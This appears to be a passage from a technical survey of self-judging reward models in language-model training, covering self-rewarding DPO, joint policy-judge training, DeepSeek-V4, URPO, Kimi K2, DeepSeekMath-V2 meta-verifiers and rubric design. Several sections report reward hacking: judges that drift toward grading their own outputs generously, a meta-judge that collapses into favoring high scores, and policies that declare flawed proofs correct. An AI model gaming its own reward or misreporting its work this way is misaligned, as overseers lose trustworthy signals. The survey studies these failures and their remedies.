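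For each new prompt, M1 generated four responses and scored each from 0 to 5, averaged over three evaluations. It used the same scoring guide for every prompt, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a training pair, unless they tied. Training M1 on 3,964 such pairs produced M2. M2 then generated and scored the responses for another 6,942 pairs, and training M2 on those produced M3.

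The training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but in place of a reward model's score it puts the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made a response than a reference model does:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

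Here $y_w$ is the higher-scoring response and $y_l$ the lower-scoring one. The update widens the gap in probability between them, so the tokens of both responses receive gradient. The tokens of the evaluations received gradient only in the initial fine-tuning. In each round, the judge scores the responses before the policy trains on them, so the preference labels stay fixed until the next round.

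With GPT-4 as evaluator, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. The model also became a better judge. Before it was trained on any examples of evaluations, its rankings matched human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. The figure was 78.7% for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. Most of the improvement came from the initial examples, and two rounds of self-judging added three points.

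Yuan and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran only three iterations in a single setting, did no safety evaluation and did not establish whether the model was hacking its own reward. Average response length more than doubled between M1 and M3, which may have influenced GPT-4's judgments. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to address this weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

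A round can also be as short as one training step. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. At each step, the current policy writes four responses to each of 32 conversations. The same model then judges each response on every criterion separately. Each conversation has about 11 criteria, so a step requires roughly 1,400 verdicts. GRPO updates the weights using only the response tokens, and the updated model both writes and judges in the next step.

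The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, also ran the training with a frozen Qwen3-32B as judge. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored each model's responses to 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations that were not in the training data. The starting model scored 0.147. Training raised the score to 0.446 with the frozen judge and to 0.486 with the current policy as judge. A further run reached 0.500 by sampling the evaluations at a higher temperature, which makes the text more varied. The current policy seems to have been the better judge, although these are single runs on one benchmark. The responses also became less concise and less readable as they grew longer.

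### Training both roles at once

In all these arrangements, judging ability changes during the main training only as a side effect of learning to write responses. Joint training gives judging a reward of its own. Its objective is a sum of two expected rewards:

$$J(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big]}_{\text{generation}} + \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(z, \ell),\; c \sim \pi_\theta}\big[m(c, \ell)\big]}_{\text{judging}}.$$

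Both terms use the same weights $\theta$. In the generation term, $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the reward that the model gives to its own response $y$. In the judging term, $z$ is a judging task, such as a question with two responses, and $\ell$ is the correct verdict. The model writes an evaluation $c$, and $m$ measures how well the verdict in $c$ matches $\ell$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the judging term counts.

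In a training step, the model writes a group of responses to a prompt, then evaluates them with the same weights. The system extracts rewards from these evaluations, and GRPO applies each response's advantage to its tokens. The same network also trains on judging tasks with known labels, where the tokens of each evaluation receive gradient according to whether the verdict was right. The evaluations of the new responses usually have no label, so in a simple version of this scheme their tokens receive no gradient.

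The generation reward depends on $\theta$ in two ways, because the same weights determine which responses the policy writes and how the judge scores them. The gradient of the generation term therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x, y)\big].$$

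When the policy and judge share weights, the gradient of the expected reward has two parts. The first makes highly rated responses more likely, and the second raises the judge's scores for responses the policy already writes. Standard GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number, so it computes only the first part. Each update still changes the judge, because it changes the shared weights.

Suppose a policy writes two kinds of response equally often, and the judge scores them 0.6 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.5. After some training, the policy writes the better kind 70% of the time, and the judge's scores have drifted to 0.7 and 0.5. The average reward is now 0.64, but the original judge would have given 0.54. Of the 0.14 rise, 0.04 comes from better responses and 0.10 from the drift in the judge's scores.

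A uniform drift like this does little direct harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. Drift is more dangerous when it favors some responses over others, or when the judge ends up passing almost everything, which leaves no differences to learn from. Dash and colleagues observed this kind of collapse when they shared weights without safeguards. Their remedy has a generation term and a judging term like those above, and subtracts a third term that penalizes "yes" verdicts on responses that did not satisfy the whole checklist.

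A system can also alternate between the two roles. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, train a model to write research reports and to choose the criteria and weights for evaluating them. Each step updates the weights for report writing with learning rate $\eta_s$, and then for evaluation with learning rate $\eta_e$. If $g_s$ and $g_e$ are the gradients of the two rewards, the combined change is

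$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta_s\left(g_s + \frac{\eta_e}{\eta_s}\, g_e\right),$$

leaving aside their KL penalty. The error is of order $\eta_s^2$. For small steps, alternating is thus nearly the same as optimizing the sum, with $\lambda$ equal to the ratio of the learning rates. The judging reward in this system needs no labels. It favors criteria that lead the model to similar conclusions in several reports on the same question, which makes it a measure of stability and not of correctness.

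*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a slower alternation. After every $n$ steps of generation training, the same policy trains for a phase on judging the answers it has just produced. In another version, the judging phase comes first and generation training starts from the resulting model.

### DeepSeek-V4's generative reward model

DeepSeek used joint training for models with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. Ye and colleagues mention that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had earlier used self-judging, comparing pairs of responses against a limited set of rubrics. DeepSeek describes its method in one paragraph in section 5.1.1 of *DeepSeek-V4*.

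DeepSeek says it dropped scalar reward models for V4 because they need extensive human annotation. Instead, it curated "rubric-guided RL data" and used a generative reward model (GRM) to evaluate the policy's rollouts. It also applied reinforcement learning to the GRM itself. The policy, which DeepSeek calls the actor, "natively functions as the GRM", so training optimizes its judging and generation together. DeepSeek claims that this makes the model's reasoning ability part of its judging, which makes the scores highly robust. It also claims superior performance with only a minimal set of diverse human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning to generalize from them.

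This was a departure from DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu and colleagues had trained as a model of its own.

The paragraph leaves out most of what another team would need to reproduce or assess the method. DeepSeek published no measurements of reward hacking and no ablation comparing the shared network with a separate or frozen judge, so no published measurements support its claims about robustness and performance. It also does not give the loss for the judging role, explain how the human annotations entered that loss, show any rubric, or describe how verdicts on criteria become a reward. The timing is unclear too, since "joint optimization" could mean a single combined update, alternating phases or something in between, and the judge could use either the current weights or a recent snapshot.

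The step belongs to the training of specialists, which comes before the final model. For domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, DeepSeek fine-tuned separate models and then trained each with GRPO. It afterwards combined more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, the method that Su and colleagues used for judges. The student minimizes

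$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ its weight. At each position, DeepSeek compares the full probability distributions over the next token, because estimates based only on the token actually written were noisy and often made training unstable.

This distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. Its loss contains no reward from a judge, so the generative reward model influenced the final model through the specialists it had helped train. DeepSeek does not report whether the final model is a good judge.

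### Evidence for the claimed benefits

The practical benefit of sharing weights is that the cluster has to run only one model. Ye and colleagues compared this with a setup in which a frozen judge ran on 32 GPUs and the policy trained on another 32. Using the current policy as the judge halved the number of GPUs and cut the time for a step early in training from 390 seconds to 254. GPU time per step fell by about two-thirds, and by slightly less late in training. They caution that the speed depends heavily on the implementation.

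Using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge saves less memory, because the system has to keep the old weights as well as the new ones. The judge is also as large as the policy. A separate judge with far fewer parameters might well take less compute than a policy the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging itself, but DeepSeek published no such comparison.

The second claimed benefit is that generation and judging draw on the same reasoning, so training one helps the other. The clearest support comes from code, where solutions can be checked for correctness. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a model that learns to write programs and to compare pairs of its own solutions, using the same rollouts for both. This model wrote better programs than one trained only to generate them, even when each had one attempt per problem. The result is evidence that the two skills share reasoning, but not that a model's judgments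 of its own work are a good source of reward on hard-to-verify tasks.

On such tasks, the results are mixed. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained better instruction following from joint training than from a separately trained generative judge. Ye and colleagues mixed 1,000 examples of GPT-4.1's verdicts into their medical training. This raised the score of Qwen3-8B from 0.354 to 0.380, with Qwen3-32B as the evaluator, but lowered the score of Qwen3-32B itself. They suspect that the larger model could already judge well enough and that the extra objective interfered with its main task. Zhu and colleagues justify their shared network by citing a correlation across models between generation and evaluation abilities. This doesn't establish that training one ability improves the other, and the ablations they describe remove or freeze parts of the system without testing two separate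 networks.

The third claim is that the judge improves along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues measured this improvement, but only in the judge's agreement with human rankings. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a more accurate judge does not always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a judge saved at step 250, with an accuracy of 79.2%, was more useful for training a policy than a later, more accurate version from the same run. Ye and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since they compared the policies trained with a frozen judge and a refreshed one.

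The policy is not necessarily the best available judge. With all their safeguards, Dash and colleagues reached 77.0% on IFEval after 100 steps of joint training, compared with 82.4% after 200 steps with GPT-OSS-20B as a separate judge. The runs differ in length, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is large. Sharing weights is most attractive when no stronger judge exists or when running one would cost too much. Shan and Shao warn that updating the policy together with its criteria or judge can create feedback loops, in which the evaluation standard drifts along with the model being assessed.

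## How the judging half is trained

A policy that judges its own answers can raise its reward by grading more generously as well as by answering better, so some of the training signal has to come from outside the loop. DeepSeek published little about that signal for V4, but other teams report using human preferences, tasks with known answers, or a second judge that checks the first one's reasons. In one project, the model assessed its own judgments with almost no outside signal, and its scores soon rose towards the maximum.

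### Human preferences and checkable answers in one loop

URPO (Unified Reward & Policy Optimization) treats judging as another task with a known answer. Lu and colleagues mix three kinds of data in the same GRPO batches: math and coding problems that a checker can grade, sets of responses with a known preference ranking, and open-ended instructions with no reference.

For the ranked responses, the model reads a question and $N$ responses in one prompt and writes a score for each. Its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of how well two rankings agree:

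$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sign}\big[(s_i - s_j)(g_i - g_j)\big].$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score for response $i$, and $g_i$ is larger for responses placed higher in the known ranking. Each pair in the right order adds one, each pair in the wrong order subtracts one, and the sum is divided by the number of pairs. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and the model scores them 9, 6 and 7. Two pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, so the evaluation gets a reward of 1/3. With only two responses, the reward is 1, 0 or −1, much like the verdict rewards for separate judges. The model samples eight evaluations of each prompt.

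For an open-ended instruction, the model writes eight responses, then scores all eight in a single prompt, and those scores are the rewards. This takes one judge call, whereas comparing every pair would take 28. Lu and colleagues introduce these instructions only after the first 100 steps, so that the model has had some practice at judging before its own scores are used as rewards.

The URPO paper compares its method with GRPO runs in which a separately trained reward model scored the responses to instructions. All runs in this table started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark, judged here by GPT-4o.

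| Source of reward for instructions | AlpacaEval | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Average of six math tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.61 | 2.08 | 24.73 |
| Scalar reward model | 36.40 | 9.59 | 32.08 |
| Separate GRM | 42.24 | 12.08 | 32.66 |
| URPO | 44.84 | 16.46 | 35.66 |

The AIME gain over the separate GRM is between two and three more problems out of 60. It is also hard to attribute to the change of judge, because only URPO's policy was trained to rank responses. A version of URPO trained without open-ended instructions, and so without self-judging, still scored 14.37 on AIME, so about half of the gain doesn't depend on the model judging itself. That version did badly on AlpacaEval, though, scoring 31.43.

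On other base models, URPO's advantage held up better in chat than in math. It beat the separate GRM on AlpacaEval by 39.25 to 36.77 with Qwen3-8B and by 41.49 to 36.15 with a Llama 3.1 variant given extra training on reasoning. In both cases, the two methods' math averages were within about a point of each other. With the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B, training was unstable and performance collapsed.

The model needed the preference data to judge well. When Lu and colleagues left it out, accuracy on RewardBench was 62.39%, compared with 84.70% when they left out the math and code data instead. They conclude that a base model can't bootstrap a reliable judge from its own scores, and these results support that. They also say that URPO's judge improves by evaluating its own responses and ends up better than the dedicated GRM, at 85.15% to 83.55%. But the 85.15% comes from the version trained without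 open-ended instructions, which never judged its own responses during training.

### Practice on tasks with known answers

The responses in preference data come from another model, usually an older one. As the policy changes, its mistakes change too, and a judge trained on a fixed set of comparisons may not recognize them. Moonshot AI addressed this in Kimi K2, released in July 2025, by training the judge further on the policy's latest responses.

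Moonshot uses K2's "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned K2 on public and in-house preference data so that it would start as a competent judge. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several responses to a prompt and ranks them by comparing pairs against a combination of rubrics.

The core rubrics describe what Moonshot generally wants from an assistant: clear and relevant answers, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Prescriptive rubrics target reward hacking. They forbid opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and explaining why the response is good. Moonshot's data team also writes rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics can be mandatory, and K2 weighs the rest against its own judgment of quality.

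K2 trains on math, coding and other checkable problems in the same period. Moonshot keeps updating the judge using the policy's fresh rollouts on those problems and the checkers' results. For instance, if K2 writes two solutions to a math problem and only one reaches the right answer, the judge could learn to prefer that one. This is a plausible version of the update, but Moonshot did not publish the loss or say how it balances these updates against the rest of training.

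These labels take almost no effort to produce, and they always concern the current policy. Moonshot expects the improvement to transfer to complex tasks without checkable answers, which are the tasks that need a judge, but it has not published an experiment without the updates. K2 had a win rate of 85.0% on the creative writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, but that result could equally come from the preference data, the rubrics or the underlying model.

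Math practice seems unlikely to fix a judge's bias toward overconfident advice, since a judge can become very good at spotting wrong solutions and still prefer such advice. Moonshot concedes that its rubrics may favor confident responses, because they penalize phrases such as "this may not be accurate" and reward a single, direct recommendation.

Training on problems with known answers can also teach a model to choose criteria. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the policy solves math problems and proposes criteria for good reasoning, such as avoiding tangents. A separate frozen judge decides which solutions meet each criterion. A criterion counts as valid if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with a correct final answer. The policy's reward for proposing criteria is the share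 that are valid.

Suppose two of four solutions are correct, and both of these and one wrong solution satisfy a criterion. The correlation between satisfying the criterion and being correct is 0.58, so the criterion is valid. A criterion that all four solutions satisfy would not be valid. The method can discover criteria that nobody thought to write down, but it needs correct answers to test them against, so it can't run on essays directly.

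### Judging the judgment

A judge trained only on whether its verdicts are correct can reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for mathematical proofs. A natural-language proof has no final answer for a checker to match, and models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then accepted them as valid.

DeepSeek's rubric for proofs has three levels. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap gets 0. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs for them with an existing model, and had mathematicians grade a sample. The judge reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws and predicts the grade. If the expert's grade is $s$ and the judge's is $s'$, the reward is

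$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the evaluation follows the required format. A judge that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof therefore still earns half the reward. And a judge that gives 0 to the same proof earns all of it, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist.

DeepSeek's remedy is a meta-judge, a judge that evaluates evaluations (DeepSeek calls it a meta-verifier). Mathematicians graded a set of the judge's evaluations, and the team trained the meta-judge to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. An evaluation gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are imaginary and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if it has other faults, such as a score that doesn't match the flaws. The judge's full reward is then a product:

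$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

A correct grade supported by one real flaw and one invented flaw now earns 0.5.

With this reward, the average quality of the judge's evaluations on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its predicted grades stayed the same. The true improvement in the judge's reasons may be smaller than measured, because the same meta-judge supplied both the reward and the measurement.

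The meta-judge does not look for flaws that an evaluation missed. Its instructions tell it to accept the error analysis in any evaluation that reports no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the expert's grade penalizes a missed flaw. DeepSeek limited the task this way because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one and takes fewer examples to learn.

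Next comes the policy, which starts from the judge's weights and learns to write proofs with the judge's grades as reward. When the team asked a policy to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the judge easily found errors. So DeepSeek made honest self-assessment part of the reward. The policy writes a proof $Y$ followed by an evaluation $Z$ of that proof, which ends in a predicted grade $s'$. The judge grades the proof, giving $R_Y = s$, and also assesses the evaluation:

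$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z).$$

The formula gives these rewards for some typical cases:

| Judge's grade for the proof | Policy's evaluation of its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grade 1, no flaws reported | 1.00 |
| 1 | Grade 0.5, based on an imaginary flaw | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | Grade 0.5, real flaws reported | 0.62 |
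| 0.5 | Grade 1, no flaws reported | 0.50 |
| 0 | Grade 0, real flaws reported | 0.24 |
| 0 | Grade 1, no flaws reported | 0.00 |

The model gets a higher reward for admitting that a proof is flawed than for denying it, and a higher one still for fixing the proof. Its best strategy is to look for flaws before finishing and repair as many as possible. Falsely claiming that a nearly correct proof is correct lowers the reward by only 0.12, so the incentive for honesty is weakest where errors are probably hardest to find. The prompt also includes a warning that cheating will be noticed and penalized.

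In the next round, the judge starts from a checkpoint that combines both skills and trains on newer proofs, whose errors are subtler and take experts longer to find. DeepSeek gradually automated the labeling of these proofs. The judge evaluates each proof many times, and the system runs several meta-judgments on every evaluation that reports flaws. An evaluation counts as valid if most of its meta-judgments confirm the flaws. If enough of the evaluations that give the proof its lowest grade are valid, that grade becomes the label. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the label is 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds, all labeling was automatic. DeepSeek reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but gives no figure.

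In the contest tests, the final model both wrote and judged proofs, using a great deal of compute. It wrote 64 proofs per problem and evaluated each one 64 times, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 evaluations. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. On problems it failed to solve, it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

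These results are stronger evidence than most in this area, because outside experts checked the work the judge had approved. They do not show how much the meta-judge or the self-assessment reward contributed, since DeepSeek published no contest results without them.

Judges for general tasks have begun to use similar rewards. *R-Align* (2026) trains a judge on preference comparisons, with a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and a meta-judge accepts its reasoning, and 0 otherwise. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a judge trained with critiques from humans. A frozen model compares the judge's evaluation, with the final choice removed, to a fixed list of points that a good evaluation should address. A program turns the result into an F1 score, which normally falls when points are missing as well as when they are wrong, so it would penalize the omissions that DeepSeek's meta-judge ignores.

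Some evidence suggests that supervising a judge's reasoning matters more on hard-to-verify tasks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges trained only with GRPO to judges that first learned to imitate the reasoning of a stronger "gold-standard" judge, and finds that access to that reasoning was essential. All three projects trained judges separate from the policy, so their results may not carry over to a network that serves as both.

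### A model that assesses its own judgments

An earlier paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), had the model supply the meta-judgments itself. It builds on the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, which trained judging only at the start. Llama-3-8B-Instruct served as policy, judge and meta-judge. The researchers first fine-tuned it on example evaluations based on human rankings, then used no further human labels.

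In each round, the model wrote seven responses to every prompt and scored each one 11 times on a five-point scale. The researchers used the average scores to choose pairs of responses for DPO. To keep responses from getting longer, they preferred the shortest response among those with nearly the best score and rejected the longest among those with nearly the worst.

To train the judge, the researchers selected the response to each prompt with the most variable scores. The meta-judge compared evaluations of that response in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The evaluations with the highest and lowest ratings formed another DPO pair. This trained the model to favor the higher-rated evaluation over the lower-rated one, without labels showing which evaluations were accurate.

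After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%. On the harder prompts of Arena-Hard, the scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. When two evaluations gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, by which point it was hardly assessing the reasoning. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score for a fixed set of responses from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which leaves little room to tell good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and then continued training on the responses alone.

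Judging ability improved less than the win rates might suggest. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the model's ranking of its own picks in 79.3% of cases, ignoring ties, compared with 78.4% without the meta-judge. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last. Improvement was also limited on responses the model had not written.

The newer *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) also avoids fresh human labels, but without having the judge evaluate itself. It constructs pairs of responses whose ranking should follow from how they were made. One model learns to write difficult tasks and another learns to solve them. The solver's answer counts as better than the task writer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. An answer assembled from solved subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. A separate scalar judge learns from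 these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

On three benchmarks of hard-to-verify tasks, J-Zero beat comparable methods by an average of 8.0 points. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the others got worse after two. The assumed order is only a good guess, though, since a report assembled from subtasks may well be more complete, but a short story written that way could easily be worse. The judge also started from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the "zero data" in the paper's full title doesn't count the preference data that model had already learned from.

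### Does skill at judging math carry over to essays?

Preference labels work for any task where people can compare responses. The other signals work for fewer tasks. Moonshot's updates need a correct answer, and DeepSeek's meta-judge needs flaws whose existence can be confirmed. A reader can confirm that an essay's third paragraph contradicts its first, but "the ending is flat" is much harder to confirm. Whether judges trained with these narrower signals help with essays depends on how well their training transfers to criticisms that are hard to confirm.

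A direct test would be to train a model to judge only math and then measure how accurately it judges essays, but none has been found so far. The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who used URPO to train the same base model on different data mixtures. The table gives each judge's accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, in percent.

| Training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
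|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.64 | 46.60 | 65.81 | 50.84 |
| Math and code, instructions | 76.40 | 48.90 | 61.35 | 62.91 |
| Preferences, instructions | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 |
| Preferences, math and code | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 |
| Preferences only (separate GRM) | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 |

Without training on preference data, the model became better at judging reasoning and easy chat pairs. It stayed close to chance on difficult chat pairs and got worse on safety. This is only a rough guide to what Moonshot's updates would do, because the model was trained to solve math problems, not to judge solutions.

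The last two rows don't seem to clearly show that reasoning skill improves judgment, though Lu and colleagues see evidence of transfer in them. Adding math and code to the preference data raised accuracy on difficult chat by almost ten points, but adding open-ended instructions instead achieved most of that gain. On reasoning pairs, where math practice ought to help most, the model trained with math and code scored two points lower than the one trained on preferences alone.

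Other results are no more encouraging. Su and colleagues' math-only judge became less accurate on safety pairs. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) studies transfer in policies, not judges. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved math almost as much as training on math with a checker, but a checker's reward soon stopped improving performance on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts were used. If judging skill follows the same pattern, Moonshot is relying on the weaker direction of transfer, from checkable tasks to open-ended ones.

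Some transfer still seems likely, because a judge that has learned to find miscalculations, contradictions and missing steps in proofs should find more of them in essays, research plans and medical advice. Transfer seems less likely for judging tone, taste and the needs of a particular reader, and long reasoning has so far done little to improve judges' accuracy on human preferences. For a team that wants a model to judge essays, there is still better evidence for training it on preference labels for essays.

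## Writing rubrics and revising them during training

A well-trained judge still gives bad rewards if it applies the wrong criteria. In most systems, a language model or experts write a rubric for each prompt before training starts, and the judge applies it unchanged to every rollout. Some newer systems revise the criteria while the policy learns.

### One question and its rubric

Gunjal and colleagues published a sample rubric for a chemistry question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The question mentions the rule that "like dissolves like" and the solubility product $K_{sp}$, which describes how readily ionic compounds dissolve. It also asks how "immulcifiers" (probably emulsifiers) could affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer says that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote seven criteria from the question and this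 answer.

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene | Essential | 5 |
| Explains "like dissolves like" by contrasting polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 5 |
| Discusses the role of $K_{sp}$, although boric acid is covalent and not ionic | Important | 4 |
| Explains, with an example, how "immulcifiers" could change solubility | Important | 4 |
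| Justifies the difference by the chemical properties of boric acid and the solvents | Important | 4 |
| Gives further examples or a short account of how solvation works | Optional | 2 |
| Must not assume that $K_{sp}$ values for ionic compounds determine the solubility of a covalent acid | Pitfall | −1 |

The positive weights add up to 24. A response that gave only the reference answer would earn 5 of those points, so most of this rubric comes from the question and from chemistry that o3-mini added. One weakness is that the criteria on polarity and chemical properties overlap, so a good explanation of polarity would probably earn 9 points for one idea. Another is that o3-mini copied the misspelling "immulcifier," so the judge has to infer that it means "emulsifier."

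Negative criteria are easy to get wrong. A careful answer satisfies the pitfall in the table by avoiding the false assumption, so a weight of −1 would deduct a point for doing the right thing. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes the mistake itself, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, so the negative weight works as intended. Gunjal and colleagues say that for the runs that added up weights, they phrased pitfalls as things to avoid and gave them a positive weight. A positive weight suits the chemistry rubric, but it would reward the omission in the bicarbonate rubric unless someone reworded the pitfall.

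### From fixed principles to criteria for each prompt

Developers used written criteria before they had rubrics of this kind. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compared responses using a list of general principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. The same list covered every prompt. Such a list takes little work to write, and anyone can read it, but a principle about avoiding harm doesn't specify that 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate is a safe first dose and 780 is not.

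Gunjal and colleagues tested a reward based on a fixed list of four criteria: the response should contain correct information, answer every essential part of the question, be concise and meet the user's practical needs. A policy trained with this list did worse than policies trained with a rubric for each prompt. On the boric acid question, a judge with the fixed list would have to work out the chemistry by itself.

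General criteria can still be useful alongside specific ones, as in Moonshot's Kimi K2, but they don't always help. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) added a fixed set of requirements to rubrics that people had written for each prompt. The policy's score rose slightly from 39.2 to 39.7 on expert science and math questions but fell from 61.0 to 59.4 on general prompts.

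### Rubrics from experts

People who know the subject are the obvious choice to write prompt-specific criteria. For HealthBench, the benchmark on which Ye and colleagues trained their self-judging model, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 medical conversations.

Rezaei and colleagues collected human-written rubrics for 1,500 general prompts and for 1,864 expert prompts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. General prompts have 10.4 criteria on average, and expert prompts have 18.0. Each criterion had to be objective, understandable on its own and limited to one requirement. Together, the criteria had to cover everything that matters without overlapping, a requirement the boric acid rubric would not have met.

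Writing more than 33,000 criteria for fewer than 2,000 expert prompts takes a lot of skilled labor, and large training sets have tens of thousands of prompts. Most teams therefore have a language model write the rubrics, and they look for ways to give it an expert's knowledge.

### Rubrics from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers for this purpose. They set four principles for a good rubric. It should draw on expert guidance, so that it includes the facts, reasoning steps and conclusions a correct answer needs. It should cover several aspects of quality, including safety, style and common mistakes. It should weight each criterion by importance, with factual correctness counting for more than clear style. Each criterion should be self-contained, so that a person or a judge can apply it without outside knowledge.

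The instructions specified 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. The models wrote an average of 7.5, close to the minimum, for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts.

The researchers then compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and a program added up the weights of the satisfied ones. Instead of the numerical weights in the rubrics, the program used 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the implicit version, the judge gave one overall score with the rubric in view, so nobody had to choose numerical weights.

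The implicit version gave the best results overall. On HealthBench, a policy trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on Likert scores, which are overall scores the judge gives without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. But the explicit version is easier to inspect, because an overall score doesn't show which criteria influenced the judge.

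Another experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric runs in this table use the implicit version.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Likert score | 23.9% |
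| Likert score, judge also sees the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric beat the plain Likert score by 12 points. Showing the judge the reference answer accounted for 7.8 of those, and converting the answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. A rubric without a reference answer did almost exactly as well as the reference answer alone. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the judge with a reference answer, but that claim is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.3 points.

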